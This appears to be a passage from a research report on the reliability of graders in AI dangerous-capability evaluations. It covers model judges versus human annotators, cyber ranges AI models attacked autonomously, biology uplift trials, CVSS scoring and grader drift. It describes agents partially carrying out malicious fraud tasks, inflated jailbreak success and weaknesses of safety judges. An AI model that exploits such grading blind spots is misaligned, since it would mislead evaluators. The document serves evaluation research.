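Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council and a Singapore government agency, asked the six judges six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was a refusal, whether it was safe and whether it contained warnings. One group of requests concerned violence and other overt harms. The other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. For English answers, the judges' agreement was:

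| Question | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 95% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is the answer safe? | 92% | 0.60 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Does it give warnings? | 81% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.13 |

The figures for violence mostly reflect how well the judges recognized refusals, because GPT-4o mini refused most of those requests or replied with a standard disclaimer. Human annotators in the studies by Ford and colleagues also agreed most about models that refused outright. Neither result shows that graders would agree about a detailed answer to a violent request.

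One judge may have caused much of the disagreement about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If one judge in six called everything unsafe and the other five called everything safe, 10 of the 15 pairs would agree, or 67 percent, and alpha would be −0.2. The observed figures, 74 percent and −0.04, are not far from these. On this reading, the judges interpreted the answers in much the same way but applied different rules. A more precise rubric could settle such a dispute, if somebody decides which rule is right.

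Some inconsistency would remain even with a better rubric. When the researchers had each advice answer reworded in ten ways without changing its substance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions the same safety verdict only 78 percent of the time. In one case it rated an English answer safe but rated the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English also lacked. The researchers observed that this judge was better at finding what an answer contained than what it left out. That weakness is worrying when the answer is a weapons plan, because a missing step may make the plan fail.

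The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. For weapons grading, the lower figures are probably the better guide, because a long technical answer that complies with the request and needs interpretation is more like the financial advice than the refusals.

### Chat answers and agents in many languages

Government institutes have compared model judges with people in two joint exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which covered chat answers in ten languages on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. In six of the languages, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent and Mandarin at 10.6 percent. In English it was below 5 percent. They disagreed most often over answers that mixed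 caution with harmful content, which the judge tended to accept.

The second exercise tested agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two model judges read the complete record of each attempt. One judge differed from the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the averages at about 23 and 28 percent. The summary concludes that model judges can give a rough indication but cannot yet reliably replace people for this kind of grading.

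Annotators passed about 35 percent of the runs. If a judge passed a similar share, disagreement of 23 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5, and 28 percent to about 0.4. When a person decided that an agent had partly carried out a harmful task and the judge decided that it had finished the task, the comparison counted this as agreement because both verdicts were "fail".

The human verdicts may not have been fully independent either. Seah and colleagues report that annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, although the organizers kept them off the main annotation sheet to reduce their influence. Annotators who looked at them might have moved toward the judges' view, in which case annotators who had never seen them would have disagreed with the judges more often. But annotators sometimes disagreed with one another about the same run, so the judges' errors don't explain all of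 the disagreement between judges and humans.

Some disputes were over whether the task was malicious. When an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, people recognized the request as malicious, but the judges classed it as benign. The judges did not need to classify the tasks, because the organizers already knew which ones were malicious, and France's institute wrote an alternative prompt without that step. Other disputes were over the agent's conduct. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. One judge wrote that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal.

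In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Schwinn and colleagues instead found far too many false alarms, partly because of how they chose their sample. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model judge errs on the side of caution, and will have to learn the direction of its errors from outputs like those it will grade.

### Grading biology answers

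The most favorable evidence comes from biology. In its 2025 work on automated grading, RAND used a model judge to score laboratory instructions written by 11 language models. It called the judge's match with human experts preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study of the judge's accuracy. It also named the order of steps as an unsolved problem in rubric design, because a procedure with every step in the wrong order can still get full marks on a checklist.

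Dev and colleagues followed this up at RAND in 2026. They measured each judge's average distance from the expert score, divided by the length of the scale, so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that the judge was always at the wrong end. In their best method, a single prompt contained the whole rubric and the judge returned a score. They tried it with five chat models:

| Material | Expert score | Error of GPT-4.1 | Error of the weakest of five models |
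|---|---|---|---|
| 48 biology answers | Average of three biologists | 0.120 | 0.263 |
| 70 records of agents ordering DNA | One biologist per record | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| 596 HarmBench answers | Votes of three people | 0.098 | 0.146 |

On a biology question whose rubric lists ten items, an error of 0.120 means the judge's total was off by 1.2 items on average. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the average covers only 48 answers and has a confidence interval from 0.086 to 0.163. The same average could come from a judge that was off by 0.12 every time, or from one that graded 42 answers perfectly and got the other six almost completely wrong. The second judge would be far more dangerous for a breach finding. Publishing the largest errors alongside the average would let readers tell the two apart.

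GPT-4.1's error of 0.038 on the agents' records, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6, is less remarkable than it seems. Under one of the more elaborate prompting methods that Dev and colleagues tried, four models had exactly the same error of 0.188, most likely because they gave practically every record the same grade. If so, the experts' grades varied so little that a judge could get within 0.188 without reading the records. GPT-4.1's error was still four fifths lower. But only one biologist graded each record, so the study cannot show whether the model came as close to the expert as a second biologist would have.

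The two RAND studies do not independently confirm each other, because Dev and colleagues took their 48 questions and expert grades from RAND's earlier work. Mistral-7B, which wrote the answers, is a fairly weak model. Its mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of a far more capable model, whose wrong answers may be fluent and nearly correct. The judges in the study were also stronger than the model they graded, but an evaluator who tests a company's newest model may have no stronger judge to use.

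Rubric design had a large effect on error, and more elaborate rubrics often increased it. When Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite the HarmBench rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. A judge that gave every answer the lowest grade would do about as badly, since people called roughly 45 percent of the answers harmful. Asking about one rubric item at a time helped some weaker models grade the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly to 0.144, though that rise may be due to chance.

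### Why the results differ

Most of the contradictions shrink when the two results being compared differ in only one or two respects. Two of the studies tested the HarmBench classifier. Gao found it right on 90 percent of a mixed set of answers. Schwinn and colleagues tested it on answers to unmodified requests, all flagged by a different judge, and found it right on 45 percent of one model's answers and 58 percent of another's. Because the classifier was the same, the difference must come mainly from the choice of answers and the standard for labeling them. A classifier's published accuracy applies to answers like those in its validation set, but attacks are often designed to produce other kinds of answers.

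Gao used the same 596 HarmBench answers as Dev and colleagues, but with different chat models and rubrics. Gao's smallest chat model gave the wrong verdict on 43 percent of them. GPT-4.1's average error of 0.098 is a slightly different measure, but it is roughly comparable to a wrong verdict on one answer in ten, which is similar to the trained classifier's error rate. The low recall of Gao's judges therefore reflects small models and untuned prompts more than any general limit on chat models. GPT-4.1's result with the rewritten rubric shows that even a capable model can be a poor judge.

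Judges did best on the biology answers, where experts had already turned the difficult judgment into a rubric. Like the non-expert graders, the judges mainly had to look for the points it listed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges whether a piece of advice was safe but gave them no reference answer, so each judge had to supply its own standard. The judges in the agent exercise had definitions of passing and failing, but had to apply them to a long record of actions that could be read in several ways.

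A checklist cannot easily capture whether a whole weapons plan would succeed. None of these studies compared a model judge with experts on that question, which Gupta and colleagues asked their panels. Their suggestion that models could give preliminary scores is reasonable for the parts of a plan with known correct answers, but it has much less support for estimates of a person's chances of carrying out the plan.

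The judges in these studies are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Current models may make fewer errors, especially in reading long records or noticing missing steps, and evaluators should measure their error rates before using the old figures to trust or reject them. Better models could still share errors, as graders with the same training do.

Some improvements come from changing what the judge is asked. Davis and colleagues show a model only the answer and ask it to infer what request the answer would satisfy. Another call to the model compares this inferred request with the real one and several decoys. For the attack whose reported success had ranged over 82 percentage points, this reduced the range to 12 points. The method is deliberately cautious about calling an attack successful and misses some answers that comply, so it is a poor fit for an evaluator who needs to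 rule out danger.

Experts can find dangerous outputs that a model judge missed by checking a random sample of those it passed, as they can with non-expert graders, but they need a large sample to rule out missed dangers. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 outputs and passes 9,800. Experts can read all 200 flagged outputs and remove the false alarms. If they also read 100 of the passed outputs and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 3 percent of the passed outputs, or nearly 300, are dangerous. To lower that limit to about ten outputs, they would have to read roughly 2,900 passed outputs and find no danger in any of them. Model judges therefore save experts a great deal of time in finding some dangerous outputs, but much less in showing that there are almost none.

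## Cyber ranges and laboratory trials that measure results directly

Evaluators can sometimes let a model attack a practice network, or give novices stand-in laboratory tasks, and record the result, rather than ask graders to predict what would happen if someone acted on the model's output. These tests remove most of the disagreement about whether an attempt worked, but people can still disagree about what counts as success and how closely the test resembles the danger a red line describes.

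### A network with no planted way in

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack on its own, usually through a long chain of steps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find.

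GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that more time or different prompting might have helped it.

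*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to recover one particular administrator's credential to succeed. Two people checking for that credential would agree on every run, whereas experts who score a written attack plan have nothing comparable to check.

The success rate is less certain than the individual results. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still succeed in all 12 of 12 runs about 5 percent of the time. More attacks on the same network would narrow this uncertainty, but they would provide little evidence about a different network.

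Even on a range, evaluators have to choose what to count. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI range, a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI reported that it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview therefore scored 30 percent to Opus 4.6's zero on completed attacks, but 69 percent to 50 on average progress. Completed attacks are the better measure for a red line about whole attacks, but average progress shows earlier that a model is getting close.

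### Whether the result meets OpenAI's threshold

AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI defines two ways to reach that level. A model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The range result bears mainly on the second, and each part of that wording needs interpretation:

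| Words in the threshold | What happened in the test | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end" | The models took control of the research systems without any login credentials at the start | Whether the attack was complete, since a setup error gave them extra access |
| "novel strategies" | They tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools | Whether this was a new strategy or skilled use of known ideas |
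| "hardened targets" | The network had many standard defenses | Whether it was hard enough, with no security team and some protections off |
| "high level desired goal" | AISI gave them an objective and no further help | Whether recovering a specified credential is a high-level goal |

The setup error, the most serious of these problems, let the models reach protected internal services earlier than AISI had intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over such a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

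The lack of defenders also limits what the result shows. In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A model could therefore succeed even if its activity was easy to detect.

Another outside test suggests that this omission could matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 percent on individual network attack tasks but 52 percent on tasks that required evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, scored about the same on evasion, at 51 percent. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successfully attacking "fully hardened targets".

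AISI's and Irregular's results can both be correct, because the two organizations tested different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". But someone who read only Irregular's assessment might reasonably decide that GPT-6 Astra had not met the second part of the threshold, while someone who read only AISI's might decide that it had, even though both readers would agree on every recorded success and failure.

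An incomplete summary of the threshold can affect the verdict. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, describes the "Critical" rating as applying to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. This covers only the first way to reach the rating, so a reader who relied on it would think that success on a single simulated network did not qualify.

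AISI ran its own test, so its observations were independent of OpenAI's, but its interpretation was less so because OpenAI had announced a "Critical" rating for Astra in September. A better check would give several security experts the run records and the threshold's wording, without OpenAI's verdict, and ask each whether the model had met the threshold. This would measure how far experts agree on the part of the finding that still depends on opinion.

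Testing with the cyber safeguards off was reasonable because the threshold concerns what a model is able to do, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the range gives no direct figure for uplift.

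### Security experts' opinions of outputs and uplift

Experts can disagree considerably when they grade cyber outputs, even on correctness. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers used a rubric to grade 237 model answers to questions from an introductory course, with a kappa of 0.41. On 365 answers from another dataset, kappa was 0.42, and a senior colleague settled the differences. These were ordinary security questions, so secrecy and uncertainty about an attacker's skill don't explain the disagreement.

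Training graders together can greatly raise their agreement. For *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored the same model outputs about web attacks. Before calibration, weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for the total score. For accuracy alone, kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, though that calculation gave no credit for scores that were close but not identical. After calibration, weighted kappa for the total score rose to between 0.93 and 0.97.

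The improvement may not carry over fully to new material. When a fourth expert rechecked the total scores, the intraclass correlation was 0.85 on the main dataset but 0.59 on a second dataset. The fourth expert's scores on the second dataset were off by only 0.33 points on average, so the correlation could be low partly because those outputs were so similar. Even so, the calibrated experts' near-perfect agreement would be a poor predictor of how a new expert would score new outputs.

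Graders can agree closely without discussion if the rubric has them judge something specific. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three model judges graded separate checkpoints in agents' responses to a break-in and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. Grading checkpoints is close to recording an outcome, because each one narrows what the grader has to decide.

Estimating uplift is much more open-ended. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts considered one attack scenario and estimated how AI at various benchmark scores would change it. They gave separate figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Like RAND's adjudicators, they followed a version of the Delphi method.

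The experts differed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But a cyber range mostly measures the chance of success, the factor on which these experts differed least. It cannot measure how many criminals would use a model or how often they would try.

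The experts' estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, which is a problem for red lines because they concern the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

### Severity scores that change with the rater

Once an exploit works, someone may still have to decide how serious the flaw is. The first part of OpenAI's "Critical" definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", but the definition doesn't name a severity scale. The industry usually uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attack requires the victim to do something, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

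Raters often answer the questions differently, even though most of the questions sound factual. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four flaws each. One question was whether an attack could affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws they analyzed on this question, about 60 percent of raters gave one answer and 40 percent gave the other. The agreement coefficients were all below 0.1. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to bring the total down to "Low".

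Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Sixty-eight percent changed the severity of at least one repeated flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed. If each rating had an independent 43 percent chance of changing, about 68 percent of people would change at least one. The inconsistency therefore seems to have been spread across the group rather than confined to a few careless raters.

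Of the ratings that changed, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the group average could have stayed almost the same while many individual raters changed their minds. The individual changes are the more worrying result for a breach finding that rests on one expert's score.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday scoring, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experienced users had found troublesome. But the flaws were of common types, and most participants often rated similar ones. An earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues cite, with 384 participants using an older version of CVSS, found that 38 percent of evaluations differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database.

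Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often people gave the officially correct answers, but those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30 percent of respondents had never read it. Putting clearer instructions in one place might therefore improve agreement more than hiring senior raters would, though the survey can't show that consulting the documentation caused people to give more correct answers.

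### Novices in a laboratory

The research organization Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Assessors who did not know each person's group judged success by fixed criteria.

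Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis devised after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

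These results all come from the same recorded work, but someone arguing for uplift would cite the intermediate steps and a skeptic would cite the completions. Hong and colleagues had registered completion as the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a measure to suit the results. Registration does not settle whether a red line should concern people who finish or people who get dangerously far.

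The laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI than written tests did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the gap between their results does not measure exactly how far written tests exaggerate the benefit of AI in the laboratory. Still, an evaluator who had predicted laboratory success from written answers would have expected a clearer advantage than the trial found.

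### One set of successes, three success rates

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND re-examined one task from the trial's AI group. Participants first had to select materials and a method, largely at a computer, and then carry out the procedure by hand. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that 60 of the 77 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as though most knew what to use but lacked the practical skill.

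Many of the 56 had requested several materials, however, and the right ones were only some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the laboratory notebooks and coded what each person had actually used in the last attempt. Each change in the rule gives a different success rate for the hands-on step:

| Rule for a correct choice | People who met it | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
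| Requested the right materials, perhaps among others | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Used the right materials in the last attempt | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| Used the right materials and a suitable method in the last attempt | 29 | 12 | 41% |

Nobody disputed the 12 successes. The success rate nearly doubled because the researchers changed their rule for who had a fair chance to succeed. The new rule also changes the explanation for the failures. Under the original rule, 44 people seemed to have failed at the hands-on step, but under the strictest rule only 17 had. The other 31 who requested materials had made mistakes about what to use or how to use it.

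This affects how much reassurance the trial offers about newer models. Better written advice might make little difference if practical skill was the main obstacle, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the 2025 models made, so the researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

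The rule based on use explains the failures better, because a person who asks for the right item along with several wrong ones may not know which to use. But the 41 percent comes from only 29 people, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 59 percent. Those who chose well may also have been more capable in general, and the researchers concede that the others might have failed at the hands-on work even with the right materials and method.

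Coding only the last attempt can also hide practical mistakes, because participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who began with the right materials, made a practical mistake and then switched to the wrong ones would be counted as having chosen the wrong materials. Leaving out the earlier mistake would make the hands-on step look easier than it was. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

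The re-coded figures cover only the AI group, so they do not by themselves change the trial's comparison between people with and without AI. To learn whether AI improved the choice of materials, coders would have to apply the same rule to both groups' notebooks, preferably without knowing which group each came from. If two coders disagreed, they could check the notebook, whereas graders who disagree about a hypothetical attack have no such record to check.

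## Graders whose standards change over time

An evaluator may call a model safe in March and dangerous in September because the model became more dangerous, because the grader started to apply a different standard (grader drift), or because the public tools that serve as the baseline for uplift changed. In the invented example below, graders score plans out of 100, and the verdict is "dangerous" if people with the model score at least ten points higher than people with only public tools.

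| What changed after March | Public tools only | With the model | Uplift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the March result) | 30 | 38 | 8 | Safe |
| The grader gives more credit for detail | 32 | 45 | 13 | Dangerous |
| The developer releases a stronger model | 30 | 44 | 14 | Dangerous |
| A new public tool works best alongside the model | 34 | 48 | 14 | Dangerous |

To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can have the grader rescore the March plans. If the gap on those plans is now 13, the grader's standard has changed. If it is still 8, the model or the baseline has changed. A higher score for new plans written with public tools alone suggests it was the baseline.

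Better public tools usually shrink the gap, so a moving baseline changes a finding from "dangerous" to "safe" more often than the reverse. It can also hide a steady rise in what people can do with AI. Suppose people score six points higher with each new model than with public tools, and public tools catch up before the next release. No release reaches the ten-point cut-off, but after five releases people score 30 points higher than they did at the start. A baseline fixed at a past date, like OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, avoids this problem, but evaluators can't easily recreate it now that search engines include AI answers.

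Ford and colleagues used a different panel for each generation of models. From the first generation to the second, the share of harmful ratings rose for GPT and Claude but fell from 62 to 55 percent for Pixtral and from 39 to 34 percent for Qwen, so a uniform change in strictness cannot explain the results. The size of each change is still uncertain. In their statistical analysis, the standard error for comparing GPT-4o with a model from the other generation is about four times that for comparing it with a model rated by the same panel.

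### Why people's standards move

A grader's standard can change within a day. After 80 plans, a tired grader may stop checking each step and go by something easier to see, such as length. The order of the outputs can matter too. A half-finished set of instructions may look alarming after ten refusals and harmless after ten complete answers. Graders also learn, so someone who has read fifty novices' plans may spot a fatal mistake they missed in the third. Both fatigue and learning appear as drift in the scores, although fatigue makes grades less accurate and learning can make them more accurate.

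If evaluators shuffle the outputs, these effects should fall about equally on plans written with and without the model, but shuffling can't help when batches arrive months apart.

Rewriting a rubric partway through grading can also change grades a lot. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners for the Thai bar graded the same 15 essay answers out of 10. They largely agreed on ten. The other five answered a question for which the official rules don't say how to grade an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits a decisive section of the law. On some of these, two examiners gave 6 to 8 and the third gave 1 or 2. If someone had added the missing rule halfway through grading, two equally good essays could have received scores about five points apart, depending on when an examiner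 read them.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for standards that change because of what graders see. They watched nine developers of language-model products use a tool that drafts automatic checks and asks the user to mark a sample of outputs good or bad. The task was to extract names and other entities from 100 tweets.

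Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but when they saw how often this happened, they wanted to pass answers that were mostly proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier ones. Those grades would have looked repeatable even though they no longer matched the participant's opinion.

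Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot settle their criteria completely before they see outputs. This conflicts with Krippendorff's requirement that graders follow instructions fixed in advance. Evaluators can largely reconcile the two by revising the rubric on a trial batch, then freezing it and grading everything from the beginning. The study shows that criteria drift happens, but its sessions lasted about an hour and it did not count how many grades changed, so it does not show how much drift matters in weapons grading.

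Later work tried to correct for such changes. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares the ratings that the same people gave to research ideas in two waves. For each person, the researchers measured how far the rating of a control idea had moved, and subtracted that amount from the second-wave ratings of ideas written by an AI system. If someone rated the control idea a point lower in the second wave, the researchers raised that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas by a point. With few control ideas, researchers using this method can mistake a chance change for drift.

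### The same judge, run twice

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same output within minutes, even though it doesn't get tired. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most probable word, so many evaluators assume its verdicts will be repeatable.

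Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this assumption on a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute, using 690 calls to models from two providers. The program did not set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent, but they still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when the judge had to take the most probable word. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set the temperature. With only seven borderline items, the test can't show how often verdicts change in ordinary grading.

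Part of the cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and the makeup of each batch can slightly alter the calculation. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different replies in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Larger studies, in which judges picked the better of two answers, found very different rates of disagreement between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, without changing versions. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on average on 0.13 percent of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9 percent. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 on 500 pairs of answers and found that 21.2 percent of outcomes changed between runs. The two models Yorke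 tested were closely matched, which leaves more near-ties, and each outcome combined two verdicts, so a change in either could alter it.

Yorke's overall score moved by only about a point, because 56 of the 105 changes between the first two runs favored one model and 49 favored the other. Judges can be much steadier on narrow questions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests how judges check whether documents are current. Repeating requests to four judges changed at most 12 of 1,152 results for any judge.

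Evaluators who repeat runs need to decide beforehand how to combine the results. If a judge flags an output in 10 percent of runs, the output will probably pass a single run, but ten runs will include at least one flag 65 percent of the time. Evaluators should also re-grade stored outputs instead of generating new ones, because the tested model's outputs vary too. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), small open models' decisions about whether to refuse changed between runs 7.8 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

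### New versions, retired judges and edited prompts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter, using three pairs of open-weight models that scored machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a small set that included specially constructed proposals, but showed no detectable change on a larger pool of ordinary ones. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93 percent of proposals. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a reader who checked only the comments might not have noticed the uniform scores.

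The remedy depends on how the scores have changed. If a new judge scores everything half a point lower, the evaluator can lower the cut-off by half a point. If the judge ranks the outputs in a different order, no new cut-off will recover the old verdicts, and Zhang and Yang advise grading everything again. They advise against using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

Providers can change the version behind a model's name without notice, or withdraw a judge. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. If this happened to the judge behind a breach finding, nobody could check whether it would repeat its verdict. An evaluator can avoid the problem by naming an exact version and, for findings that may face a challenge, using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy. Freezing a judge this way fixes its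 standard but doesn't correct its errors, and its verdicts may still vary from run to run.

Editing a judge's instructions can change many outcomes while barely moving the average score. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the overall score moved by half a point but 26.9 percent of outcomes changed, 6.7 points more than repeat runs would explain. Another version of the prompt asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It was much more repeatable, with 5.6 percent of outcomes changing between runs, but the judge called more than twice as many ties, so choosing the most repeatable prompt would have meant adopting a different standard.

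An edit can also have too little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for grading health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 percent reversed in one set of cases and 32.2 percent in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. An evaluator can't tell from the wording of an edit how many verdicts it will change, and has to re-grade old outputs to find out.

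### Testing graders with old outputs

Evaluators can check human graders for drift by returning earlier outputs to the queue without telling them, much as researchers have retested fingerprint examiners after months. Random inconsistency should change verdicts in both directions, as it did among the scorers who revised their severity ratings of software flaws, while drift should move most of the changed verdicts in the same direction. Memorable outputs are poor choices for this test because the grader may remember the earlier verdict.

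An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs that graders score again at intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors with human labels to monitor a model judge. The outputs and labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

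Frequent checking can cause false alarms. A common method tests for a change at the 5 percent level whenever a new score arrives, and in Li's experiment it raised an alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against "no change", starting with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the scores are checked.

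An invented example shows how anchors can explain a rise in flagged outputs. An expert panel flags 60 of 1,000 outputs from a model in March and 105 of 1,000 from its successor in September. Both times, the panel also grades the same 400 anchors without knowing which they are:

| March verdict on the anchor | Anchors | Flagged in September | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 76 | 95% |
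| Safe | 320 | 16 | 5% |

If the panel applied its September standard to the March outputs, it would flag about 95 percent of the 60 it flagged before and 5 percent of the 940 it passed. That makes 57 + 47, or 104 flags, almost exactly the number in September, so the change in standard is enough to explain the rise.

Drift adds more flags to the new outputs than to the anchors because a larger share of the new outputs started out as "safe". Comparing the overall anchor rates would therefore have been misleading. The panel flagged 20 percent of the anchors in March and 23 percent in September, a rise of three points, while flags on new outputs rose by 4.5 points. An evaluator who subtracted one rise from the other would have wrongly attributed the remaining 1.5 points to the new model.

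The estimate is still rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5 percent figure runs from about 3 to 8 percent, so the expected number of flags could be from about 86 to 132, and the new model could be slightly more or less dangerous than the old one. The calculation also assumes that the anchors are like the ordinary outputs, which may not hold. In Zhang and Yang's Gemma result, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the larger pool.

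### Estimating each grader's severity

Many-facet Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimate how severe each grader is while allowing for differences between the outputs. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), rewritten here for danger scores, is:

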